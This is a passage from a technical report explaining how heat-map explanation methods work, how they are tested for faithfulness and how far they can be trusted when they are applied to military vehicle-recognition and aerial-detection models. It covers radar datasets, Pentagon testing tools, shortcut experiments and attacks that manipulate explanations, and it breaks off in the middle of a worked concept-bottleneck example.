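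The colour of the cover also affects the heat map. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial*, a guide to heat-map software for Pentagon testers, warns that covering a dark background with black may have little effect, while a white cover could look like the white object the model is searching for. It recommends using the dataset's average grey. In radar images, a vehicle casts a shadow, a dark area from which no echo returns. Covering that shadow with black changes almost nothing, so the map would show the shadow as unimportant even if the model depended on it.

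### Following the gradient

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. A computer can find the gradients for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network, much as it does in training when it adjusts the weights. The simplest gradient method, often called saliency, colours each pixel by the size of its gradient and ignores the sign. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as a couple of ordinary runs.

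Saliency can miss a feature the model relied on, because a score can level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network with one input, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, a small change in x doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and saliency gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. For the same reason, a saliency map could leave a gun barrel blank if the barrel had already raised the model's score to the point where it levels off.

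Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path. The engineer picks a baseline image that stands for "nothing there", usually plain black, and fades from it to the real image in small steps. For pixel i the result is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

where x is the image, x′ the baseline, F the model's score, and α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (full image). In the tiny network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance travelled, 2 − 0, gives 1, which is exactly how much the output changed.

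The values for all pixels always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. If the image scores 0.84 and the baseline scores 0.02, the pixel values add up to 0.82. In practice the computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough.

The first factor in the formula, x_i − x′_i, is zero for a pixel as dark as the baseline, so that pixel gets no credit even if the network relied on it. Bauer and colleagues used black baselines for their radar images, so their integrated-gradient maps could hardly have shown reliance on the darkest parts of a shadow. They mention alternatives, such as random noise or the image itself with noise added, and one of the methods they tested, GradientSHAP, averages over several noisy baselines.

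Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with the network's internal features instead of its pixels. Many image networks have convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and produce a set of grids called feature maps. One grid might have high values wherever something wheel-like appears, for example. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last such layer and then:

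1. calculates the gradient of the score for "tank" with respect to every cell of every feature map;
2. averages the gradients over each feature map, which gives that map a single weight;
3. adds the feature maps together, each multiplied by its weight;
4. sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result to the size of the image.

The Grad-CAM map is max(0, Σ α_k A^k), where A^k is feature map k and α_k is its weight. Grad-CAM takes very little compute because it requires only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its maps are blurry. The grid in Selvaraju and colleagues' examples has 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, which could contain a whole vehicle in a drone picture.

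Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An earlier method, CAM, required engineers to rebuild the end of the network and retrain it, which raised classification error from 30.4% to 33.4% in their comparison. Grad-CAM is applied after training, so it gave similar maps from the original network without this loss of accuracy. However, a coarse map of where the evidence lay provides only modest interpretability.

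### Fitting a simpler model

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", treats the black box as something to imitate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for any classifier, of text as well as images. For an image, the software first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random selections of them, runs the model on each altered picture, and fits a linear formula to the results:

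g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_Mz_M

Here z_k is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and φ_k is the weight the fit assigns to that superpixel. The heat map colours each superpixel according to its weight. The formula is too simple to reproduce a deep network in general, but it only has to roughly match the network on variations of one picture.

KernelSHAP uses the same kind of formula but chooses the fit so that the weights approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint gain among its contributors. Suppose the score for "tank" is 0.10 with the turret and tracks both hidden, 0.50 with only the turret visible, 0.30 with only the tracks visible, and 0.80 with both visible. Revealing the turret first adds 0.40, and then revealing the tracks adds 0.30. In the other order, the tracks add 0.20 and the turret adds 0.50. Averaging over the two orders gives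 the turret 0.45 and the tracks 0.25, which add up to the full gain of 0.70.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly as parts are added. Four parts can be put in 24 orders, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels to put in order. KernelSHAP therefore groups the pixels and samples combinations of those groups.

Two sound methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because only that one limits the result. Shapley values split the credit equally because neither input raises the result above zero on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. When a tester sees two different heat maps of the same tank, the maps may differ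 because the methods define importance differently.

Bauer and colleagues made maps of each image with nine methods for each of their six radar networks. KernelSHAP's maps were noisy because its square patches often covered both vehicle and background, while occlusion gave cleaner maps centred on the target. On one image of an American M35 cargo truck, all nine methods marked the same bright point at the tip of the vehicle. The maps also differed between two networks with fairly similar accuracy. Those for the large VGG16 concentrated on the vehicle, while those for the much smaller MNASNet showed less clearly how much the network relied on the vehicle and how much on its shadow. A developer could investigate this difference by testing both networks at radar angles that shorten the shadow.

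### When the model reports many objects

A classifier gives one list of scores per image, so there is one number to explain. A detector may report forty vehicles in a drone image, each with its own box, label and score. Each vehicle needs its own map, and the location of its box needs explaining too. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that engineers can adapt LIME and RISE to detectors, but the maps mainly explain the label and leave out the location.

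Masking creates a further difficulty because the detector's whole output changes when part of the image disappears. Boxes shift, merge or vanish, and the engineer has to decide which of the new boxes corresponds to the old one. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this with D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors. The user picks the detection to explain. For every masked image, the software compares that detection with each box the detector now proposes and multiplies three numbers:

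- the overlap of the two boxes (intersection over union);
- the similarity of their class scores;
- the detector's score for whether the new box contains any object at all, if it produces one.

A box with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object score of 0.7 gets a match score of 0.50, the product of the three. One low number lowers the whole product, so a box in the right place with the wrong label counts for little. The highest match score in each masked image becomes the weight of that mask, and the map is the weighted sum of all the masks. The same masked images work for every detection in the picture, so explaining forty vehicles takes hardly more model runs than explaining one.

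D-RISE can also help explain why a detector missed an object. The user draws a box around the object, and the software looks for image regions that make the detector more or less likely to propose a similar detection. Gradient methods have no obvious starting point here because the detector produced no output for that object to trace back.

Petsiuk and colleagues found that object detectors often relied on things outside the bounding box, such as ski poles for skis or a tap for a sink. Such context can help in ordinary photographs, but a target recognition system might label a launcher partly because of the trucks that usually park beside it.

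*Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery* (Ben Hassine, 2025), a student project at the German Aerospace Center, applied several heat-map methods to a detector trained on aerial pictures of vehicles. The maps mostly highlighted roofs and shadows. In one image the detector had missed a vehicle, and D-RISE marked a building in front of it as lowering the score. When Ben Hassine blacked out the building, the detector found the vehicle with a confidence of 0.51. This test is much stronger evidence for the explanation than the heat map alone, though it is a single case.

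Grad-CAM did badly on the same detector, YOLOv11, which proposes 8,400 boxes per image and scores each one from a single grid cell. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and stretching the result over the image produces a meaningless blob or noise. Ben Hassine got better maps by tracing each contributing cell back to the pixels that affect it. On three example images, these maps scored about as well as the masking methods or better, and took far less computing. The same approach can explain a box's width or height separately, which would help a developer whose detector draws boxes in the wrong place.

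Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that masking requires. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) presents D-CLOSE, which hides superpixels of several sizes and needs fewer samples than D-RISE. According to Ben Hassine, D-CLOSE discards regions that lower the score, so it is little help in explaining a missed vehicle. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) review these methods in *Explaining What Machines See* and describe research on explaining detectors as scarce compared with work on classifiers.

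### When a contractor withholds the model

Saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM require the network's weights, or at least software that can compute gradients through it. Masking and surrogate methods require only the ability to submit images and read the scores. An armed force may therefore be limited to masking and surrogate methods if a contractor treats the network as a trade secret and delivers it without access to its weights or gradients.

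| Method | Needs the model's internals | Computing per image |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Yes | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 20 to 300 calls |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | One forward and part of a backward pass |
| Occlusion | No | One run per patch, plus the original |
| D-RISE | No | 1,000 to 5,000 runs |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | No | Often hundreds or thousands of runs |

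The slow methods are therefore the ones a government tester can use without the contractor's cooperation. But if a sealed program reports only "tank" and no score, the tester can see when the label changes but not the gradual score changes needed for a detailed map. And if the program's licence limits the number of images, a few thousand altered copies of one picture may exceed the limit. A buyer who wants heat maps should write access to scores, and preferably to gradients, into the contract.

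### Showing similar training cases

Software can also explain an output by showing the analyst examples from the training data, which Bauer and colleagues call instance-based explanation. In a simple version, the engineer stores the network's internal features for every training image. When a new image arrives, the software finds the stored images with the closest features and displays them with their labels. An analyst who sees "tank" beside five photographs of snow-covered trucks would know something had gone wrong without first learning to read a heat map.

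A more demanding version measures influence instead of resemblance, by estimating how the output would have differed if a particular image had been missing from the training data. Retraining the network without each image in turn would be too slow, so researchers use approximations. This version suits a developer looking for a mislabelled image that has caused the model to make mistakes.

Explaining a decision by showing similar training images leaves an ambiguity that heat maps lack, because viewers can't tell what the images have in common. Five tank images may count as similar only because the tanks all stand on the sand of the same test range. This method also needs the training images, whereas heat maps need only the model and the new image. A contractor may not hand over the training images, and an armed force may consider them too secret to load onto a system in the field.

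### From DARPA's programme to Pentagon testing

DARPA's explainable AI programme helped pay for RISE and D-RISE. It also led to the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), a collection of open-source software maintained by the American company Kitware. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes the part that makes heat maps. At the time, all the software's methods used only a model's inputs and outputs, so that it would work with any model. It covers classifiers, detectors, image search and agents that learn by trial and error.

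Hu and colleagues explain the need for the toolkit with a hypothetical case similar to the network that identifies a tank by the ground around it. Two aircraft detectors are equally accurate, but one relies on wings and engines while the other relies on the shadow that a certain aircraft casts.

They then compared two real detectors on VisDrone, a public collection of about 10,000 drone images with more than 540,000 labelled objects. TPH-YOLOv5 scored 30.8 and CenterNet 25.9 on mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. In sample images, both found mostly the same pedestrians with high confidence. The maps showed that TPH-YOLOv5 relied more on heads and feet, and CenterNet more on torsos. For cars, TPH-YOLOv5 seemed to rely more on side mirrors.

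The heat maps suggest that TPH-YOLOv5 might struggle with people standing behind a low wall, which a tester could check with suitable images. Hu and colleagues did not run such a check, and they leave open whether any property of the maps predicts how well a detector will cope with new conditions. One model had already scored higher on accuracy, and the maps gave no reason to prefer another.

The toolkit then moved into the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office that builds software for testing AI models across the armed forces. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) announced in November that the first phase was complete and that the company had won $2.2 million for another year. The money also covered the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which alters images to imitate blur, noise and other conditions a sensor might encounter.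 Kitware wanted to combine the two toolkits so that testers could see why a model fails as conditions get worse.

A published guide to NRTK applies five levels of blur and five of noise to 26 VisDrone images and measures the sharp fall in a YOLO11 detector's accuracy. It also makes D-RISE maps at each level to check whether the important regions still lie on the labelled objects. These maps use only 150 masks per image. OpenTeams shows that a map from 200 masks is still noisy and that 1,000 give a clearer picture of which parts of a person mattered, so the guide's maps are best taken as a demonstration.

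In JATIC's software, XAITK is part of a package called checkmaite, which runs various tests on a model and presents the results as slides. OpenTeams advises testers to run most of the tools on whole datasets but to use XAITK only on a few interesting images, such as those on which two models disagree or an attack has succeeded. This is partly because of the computing required and partly because a person has to interpret every map. XAITK scores run from −1 to 1, but the colour scale varies between detections, so the same red can mean a strong influence in one map and a weak one in another.

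The 2024 award was for one year, so it does not show whether the Pentagon was still funding XAITK in 2026. The code is open source, so testers can use it even if the funding has ended. The public material consists of announcements and worked examples on civilian images, and none of it reports a case in which a heat map led the Pentagon to reject or repair a model.

### The cost in computing time

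If a detector takes 20 milliseconds per image, 1,000 masked copies take 20 seconds and 5,000 take 100 seconds. Using 5,000 masks on a data-centre processor, Petsiuk and colleagues measured times of the same order, about 70 seconds per image for the fast detector YOLOv3 and about 170 for the slower Faster R-CNN. Small objects take longer because they need more masks, and most objects in aerial images are small. Ben Hassine reports that gradient methods took under 200 milliseconds, but those were the methods that failed on YOLOv11.

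A heat map that takes twenty seconds to produce is fast enough for a developer but far too slow for a pilot. For target selection, whether it is fast enough depends on what needs a map. At the pace of the war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, one processor could produce a map for every target in under two hours, and an analyst would need longer than that to study them. Explaining every detection in a video feed would take far more computing time. At 30 frames per second and one map per frame, a single second of video would take ten minutes.

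One solution is to explain only some detections. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, describe Digital Shield, a system for finding military equipment in aerial images of Saudi Arabia. Its detector, a version of YOLOv8, runs continuously at 35 frames per second on a powerful graphics card at a ground station. A separate module produces explanations with SHAP, the family of methods to which KernelSHAP belongs, in three situations:

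- the detection belongs to a high-priority class, such as a tank, an artillery piece or a military aircraft;
- its confidence score falls in an uncertain range, for example 0.4 to 0.6;
- the operator asks for an explanation.

Heat maps are meant to help operators dismiss false alarms, such as when a detector mistakes a desert shadow for a truck. The second trigger can miss such errors because it assumes that doubtful detections get middling scores, and image networks under simulated cloud gave many of their wrong answers high scores. A shadow labelled "military truck, 0.9" would set off neither automatic trigger if trucks were not on the priority list. A column of thirty tanks, however, would set off thirty explanations at once.

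Al-Omari and colleagues call the system real-time and explainable, but its 35 frames per second is the speed of detection alone. They do not report how long an explanation takes, and they leave testing its quality and its effect on operators for later work. They expect that fitting the software onto a drone would require storing its numbers less precisely. This saves power and time but might change both the detections and the explanations.

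## Testing whether a heat map is true to the model

People tend to accept a heat map when it highlights the object they would have looked at themselves, but such a map may not be faithful to the model. Software that coloured the brightest thing in every picture would often highlight the tank in a picture labelled "tank", without using the model. A faithful map can also look wrong, because if a network identifies tanks by the road beside them, the map will highlight the road.

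Testers cannot check a heat map against a known correct one, because nobody can label the pixels that a network with millions of weights relied on, as people can label the tank in a photograph. If a map highlights the road instead of the tank, a tester cannot tell from the map alone whether the model relied on the road or the map is wrong. A correct output does not show that the map is accurate either. Bauer and colleagues repeat Cynthia Rudin's warning that the maps for images a model gets right can look much like the maps for similar images it gets wrong.

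### Four tests of a map

Researchers therefore change something and see how the map or the model's score responds. Bauer and colleagues applied four tests to their radar networks.

Faithfulness correlation measures whether hiding the pixels that a map marks as important lowers the model's score. The software hides a random set of pixels S, adds up the map's values for those pixels, and records how far the score falls. After many repetitions it calculates

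faithfulness = corr( Σ g_i for all pixels i in S, f(X) − f(X_S) )

where g_i is the map's value for pixel i, f(X) is the score for the full image and f(X_S) is the score with S hidden. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the map predicts the drops well.

Take the tank picture cut into four cells, which scored 0.84 when nothing was hidden. The occlusion map gave the turret 0.50, the tracks 0.24, the trees 0.02 and the ground −0.03. Hiding two cells at a time gives these results:

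| Hidden cells | Sum of map values | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Trees and ground | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Tracks and ground | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Tracks and trees | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Turret and ground | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Turret and trees | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Turret and tracks | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The correlation is 0.99. For a faulty map that swapped the values of the turret and the ground, it would be −0.60.

The colour of the cover affects this test just as it affects occlusion. With a black cover, a map that correctly marked a radar shadow as important would score badly. The test also favours occlusion, which makes its maps by the same operation the test uses to check them.

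To measure robustness, the software alters the image slightly several times, makes a new map each time, and averages the distances between the new maps and the original. A low average is better, on the assumption that similar images should have similar maps. According to *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), post-hoc methods often do badly on this test because slight changes in the input can produce widely differing explanations. But a stable map may still be false, since one that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable.

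Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is. It uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. The software sorts the sizes of the d pixel values from smallest to largest, v₁ to v_d, and calculates

G = 1 − 2 × Σ (v_k / Σv) × (d − k + 0.5) / d

A map of four cells scores 0 if all the values are equal and 0.75 if one cell holds all the value. With thousands of pixels, the maximum is close to 1. A sparse map is easier to read, but it can still highlight the wrong place.

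The random-logits test checks whether a map depends on the class it is meant to explain. The software makes one map for the true label, such as "tank", and another for a randomly chosen label, such as "truck", and measures how similar they look. Low similarity is good because the evidence for a tank should differ from the evidence for a truck. The test changes only the label, so it does not directly check whether a map depends on the model's parameters, which is the purpose Bauer and colleagues give for this kind of test. A direct check has to change the parameters themselves.

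### Maps that survive random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested directly whether heat maps are true to the model. A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so changing the weights should change an explanation of the network. The paper's simplest illustration is a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The explanation is the model's gradients with respect to its inputs, w₁ and w₂, so it changes when the weights do.

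"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared heat maps from trained image networks before and after replacing the networks' weights with random numbers, either in a single layer or in successive layers until no trained weights remained. A network with entirely random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two methods whose maps barely changed: guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM for a sharper picture. Both had done well on other measures. Adebayo and colleagues also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, and some methods were insensitive to that change too.

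*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that a heat map may look coherent even when it is unrelated to the model's decision. For example, an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sudden changes in brightness, can draw a clear outline of a tank without any trained network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the task. In its experiments, each picture held more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed the test. When a picture has only one object, the trained and random networks may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight. Images in MSTAR, DARPA's radar dataset,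 have only one object, so a method that failed the test on MSTAR would not necessarily be useless elsewhere.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both randomisation tests to detectors. Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at City, University of London, ran the weight test on the detector YOLOv5 with Grad-CAM. The maps for "car" changed noticeably as layers were randomised, which Hogan, comparing them by eye, counted as a pass. Maps that pass this test can still show an operator little about what makes a vehicle a truck. Hogan's maps concentrated on the middle of the object when the detector was confident, apparently because YOLO detectors predict the centre of each box.

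### Nine methods on six radar networks

The Sandia study applied all four tests to its six vehicle-recognition networks, which had learned from simulated radar images:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 134.3 million | 93.82% |
| VGG13 | 129.0 million | 93.98% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 11.2 million | 93.01% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 7.2 million | 87.29% |
| MNASNet | 0.84 million | 89.51% |
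| ShuffleNet | 0.35 million | 91.15% |

Bauer and colleagues made heat maps of 400 images with nine methods. Five were saliency, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, occlusion and KernelSHAP. The other four were feature ablation, which is occlusion with patches that do not overlap; Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness; deconvolution, which sends the network's features backwards through reversed layers to form a picture; and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline image. The software lacked one of DeepLIFT's rules.

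No method came out best. MNASNet's maps were among the less faithful with most methods but ranked much higher with Input×Gradient. A tester using only deconvolution would have concluded that only the two EfficientNets had faithful maps, but all six networks looked good with feature ablation. Saliency maps had low faithfulness on every network, but they were sparse, which is desirable.

A contractor could therefore report a good result for almost any of these networks by choosing a suitable method and test. Bauer and colleagues recommend using several of each. This helps only if the tester keeps the results separate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that faithfulness, stability, sanity checks and usefulness to people are different quantities. Good sparseness cannot make up for poor faithfulness. The study used the software's default settings, so the rankings might also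 change with other settings.

Bauer and colleagues then checked which parts of the image the maps marked as important. They used image processing to outline the vehicle and its shadow, and scored how well each map picked out each region. One measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the map's n highest values that fall inside a region of n pixels. If the vehicle covers 500 pixels and 400 of the map's top 500 values fall on it, the score is 0.8.

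These scores also reflected the visible difference between the maps for VGG16 and MNASNet. On all three measures that Bauer and colleagues compared in detail, both networks' maps favoured the vehicle over the shadow, but the gap was clearer for VGG16. They conclude that VGG16 relies more heavily on the target.

They treat these scores as information about the model, not as a test of the map. A faithful map may not lie on the vehicle, where an expert might expect it, because the network may have learned something else. Used this way, the scores are only as good as the maps, and maps made with a black baseline are weak on shadows. Bauer and colleagues suggest studying shadows with deconvolution, saliency and Input×Gradient instead. But saliency had low faithfulness on all six networks, deconvolution looked faithful on only two, and Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by pixel brightness,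 which is close to zero in a shadow. It remains uncertain how much MNASNet relied on the shadow.

### The dispute over background in MSTAR

Radar researchers disagree about whether networks trained on MSTAR recognise vehicles or the ground around them. Earlier work had suggested that networks could classify MSTAR images from clutter, the radar echoes from the background. In *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) concluded from their heat maps that their network used only the target and that clutter "plays no role".

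Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, reached the opposite conclusion at China's National University of Defense Technology. They divided each image into target, shadow and clutter and calculated a Shapley value for each region. With only three regions there are eight combinations to try, so they did not have to sample. For each combination they kept some regions, filled the rest with faint random noise, and recorded the score for the true class before softmax. They averaged the results of five runs and expressed each region's value as a share of the total:

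| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31% | 41% | 28% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34% | 33% | 33% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 95.8% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

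In four of the eight networks, the background contributed more than the vehicle. ConvNeXtTiny was the most accurate and also relied most on background clutter. MSTAR's test images show scenes similar to those in the training images, and the radar's viewing angle differs by only two degrees, so a network can learn the background and still do well.

The way DARPA's dataset was collected makes this possible. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the collection and scene for eleven targets. Three armoured vehicles, the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70, share one scene, and the other eight targets share another. A network that recognised the scene could narrow the choice to three or eight targets without using the vehicle at all, but it would need finer differences to narrow it further. Li and colleagues note that the scenes are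 all flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the plants affect the echoes.

They traced part of the effect to the ratio between the brightness of the target and that of the clutter:

SCR = 20 × log₁₀(average target brightness / average clutter brightness)

In MSTAR, the ratio of target brightness to background brightness differs between classes, and the pattern is similar in the training and test images. Li and colleagues rescaled the background so that every image had a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels (a target four times as bright as its background has a ratio of about 12 decibels). The contribution of background clutter fell, which supports their explanation, but the larger networks still relied on the clutter's texture. For the four classes with the lowest ratios, A-ConvNet's target region had a negative value, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise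 helped the network identify it.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a heat map can hide a weak influence spread over a large area. Suppose a vehicle covers 1,000 pixels, each with an influence of 6 units, and the background covers 14,000 pixels, each with 0.3. Each background pixel has one-twentieth the influence of a vehicle pixel, so it looks blue on the map. But adding up the pixels in each region gives 6,000 units for the vehicle and 4,200 for the background, so the background has 41% of the total influence. The two teams may also have used networks that relied on clutter to different degrees.

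Li and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they tested eight networks and observed the effect of changing the background. Their percentages are less certain than the general finding. A network may react to a patch of artificial noise partly because the noise is unfamiliar, and not only because a clue has been removed. The outlines of the three regions came from computer models of the vehicles and did not always match the radar image, so some echoes from a vehicle may have been counted as clutter.

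MSTAR networks may have learned other shortcuts. In Milligan's experiments with off-centre and rotated vehicles, accuracy fell from 93% on MSTAR to 41% on the newer dataset. The results cover different numbers of classes, seven and ten, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide. The drop could come from relying on centred targets as easily as from relying on the background.

### Planting a clue and looking for it

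Testers can know part of what a heat map should highlight if they deliberately give the model a shortcut. Hogan trained a YOLOv5 detector on VisDrone's training images with an artificial marker added at the centre of every car, and trained a control detector on the unaltered images. When Hogan removed the marker from a car in one test image, the biased detector called the car a van, which showed that it relied on the marker.

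Hogan explained the detections with a version of KernelSHAP that divides the area around an object into patches of similar pixels. In the example image, the marker was dark red on the biased detector's map but light blue on the control's map, which means it had a slight negative influence there. Across a random tenth of the test set, the biased detector's map peaked on the marker 92% of the time.

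A harder test required the most important patch and the marker to have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. The maps passed for 70% of medium and large objects but only 52% of objects under 27 pixels across, and objects in aerial pictures are usually small. The 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds because the marker was always at the centre of the car, so a map that highlighted the centre of every object would also have found it. The control detector's map is better evidence, though it comes from a single example.

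Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, built the control into the whole experiment. They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained networks in three settings:

- a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue;
- the same watermark on half of each, which made it useless;
- no watermark at all.

The networks in the first setting learned the shortcut. Their score for ranking dogs above cats, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. A useful map should therefore have given the watermark much more importance for these networks than for the others.

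Five heat map methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three settings, even for networks trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether it had been a real clue or a useless one explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave similar pictures.

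Clark and colleagues then reversed the encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks performed about as well as before, but some heat-map methods now gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings. The researchers conclude that the maps mostly followed whatever stood out in the image, and that brightness often mattered more than edges.

Clark and colleagues tested deconvolution, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, all of which Bauer and colleagues also used. Because vehicles are usually bright and central in radar images, these methods might highlight them whatever the network had learned, which weakens the claim that VGG16 relied on the target. The contrast with MNASNet is better supported because both networks received the same images. The watermark experiment did not cover Grad-CAM, LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, so it does not directly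 contradict Hogan's result or the Fraunhofer maps.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of software that spots AI-made images, sets a stricter standard. It accepts a map only if deleting the highlighted area changes the score more than deleting the area chosen by the best of three controls that ignore the model: random noise, a blob in the centre, and an edge map. The margin must also be statistically distinguishable from zero.

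Few results from aerial images meet that standard. Hogan, for example, added noise to VisDrone images wherever Grad-CAM showed high importance. About 38% of the detections no longer had a match, and confidence in the rest fell by 78% on average. Hogan did not compare this with the same amount of noise in random places, which might also have badly obscured small objects, so these drops are not strong evidence that the maps are true to the model.

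*Evaluating Explainability in Safety-Critical ATR Systems* (Buhrmester, Muench and colleagues, 2026) addresses these concerns in automatic target recognition. It assesses the limitations of post-hoc methods and possible routes to more robust explanations.

### Manipulated explanations

An adversary can also make a map false on purpose. Small changes to an image, sometimes invisible to people, can make a network give the wrong label, and similar changes can alter the explanation. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that change only the map, only the label, or both.

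An attack that changes the label but not the map is a particular problem for an operator who uses the map as a check. The software might label a truck as a tank while the map still highlights the vehicle in red, as it did before the attack. An attack that changes only the map could make a correct detection look like a mistake, so that an analyst dismisses it or wastes time on it. The usual robustness test gives little warning of either attack, because it measures the effect of ordinary small changes, while an attacker looks for the most damaging ones.

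The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and add the altered images to its training data with the correct labels. Hahnemann and colleagues tested it on Grad-CAM, which is particularly easy to manipulate. Standard adversarial training doesn't take explanations into account, but it protected them very well and did better than defences designed for the purpose. It was also faster. In one comparison, three standard versions took 91 to 96 seconds to train, while versions that included explanations took about ten minutes.

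But every defence tested reduced accuracy on unaltered images, by between 5 and 22 percentage points. For comparison, fewer than seven points separated the best and worst of Sandia's six radar networks. The defences therefore involve a trade-off between accuracy and explanations that hold up under attack. The experiments used pictures of everyday things such as cats, ships and trucks, so the loss on military images could be larger or smaller.

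Models hardened against one kind of attack on their explanations generally resisted other kinds too, including attacks that aimed to produce a different false heat map. Developers therefore do not have to guess exactly what an enemy wants the operator to see. However, stronger or new attacks often succeed against models hardened in this way.

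## Target recognition models built to be interpretable

Post-hoc heat maps can misrepresent how a model reached its result, so some researchers build recognition models designed so that a person can follow their steps. Most of these models still begin with a neural network that nobody can follow, and only the later steps can be inspected. A model's usefulness to an operator depends on what the network passes to those later steps.

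### Naming the parts before the vehicle

A concept bottleneck model first scores features that people can name, such as "turret" or "tracks", and then works out the class from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) defines it as two functions. The first, f, turns an image x into a list of concept scores, and the second, g, turns that list into an output:

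ŷ = g(f(x))

The first function is usually a deep network, but the second can be as simple as a weighted sum.

Suppose an aerial photograph shows a tank with a camouflage net over its turret. The network scores three concepts, and the model multiplies each score by one weight for "tank" and another for "truck":

| Concept | Score | Weight for "tank" | Adds to "tank" | Weight for "truck" | Adds to "truck" |
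|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turret | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Tracks | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Cargo bed | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Total | | | 0.2 | | 0.8 |

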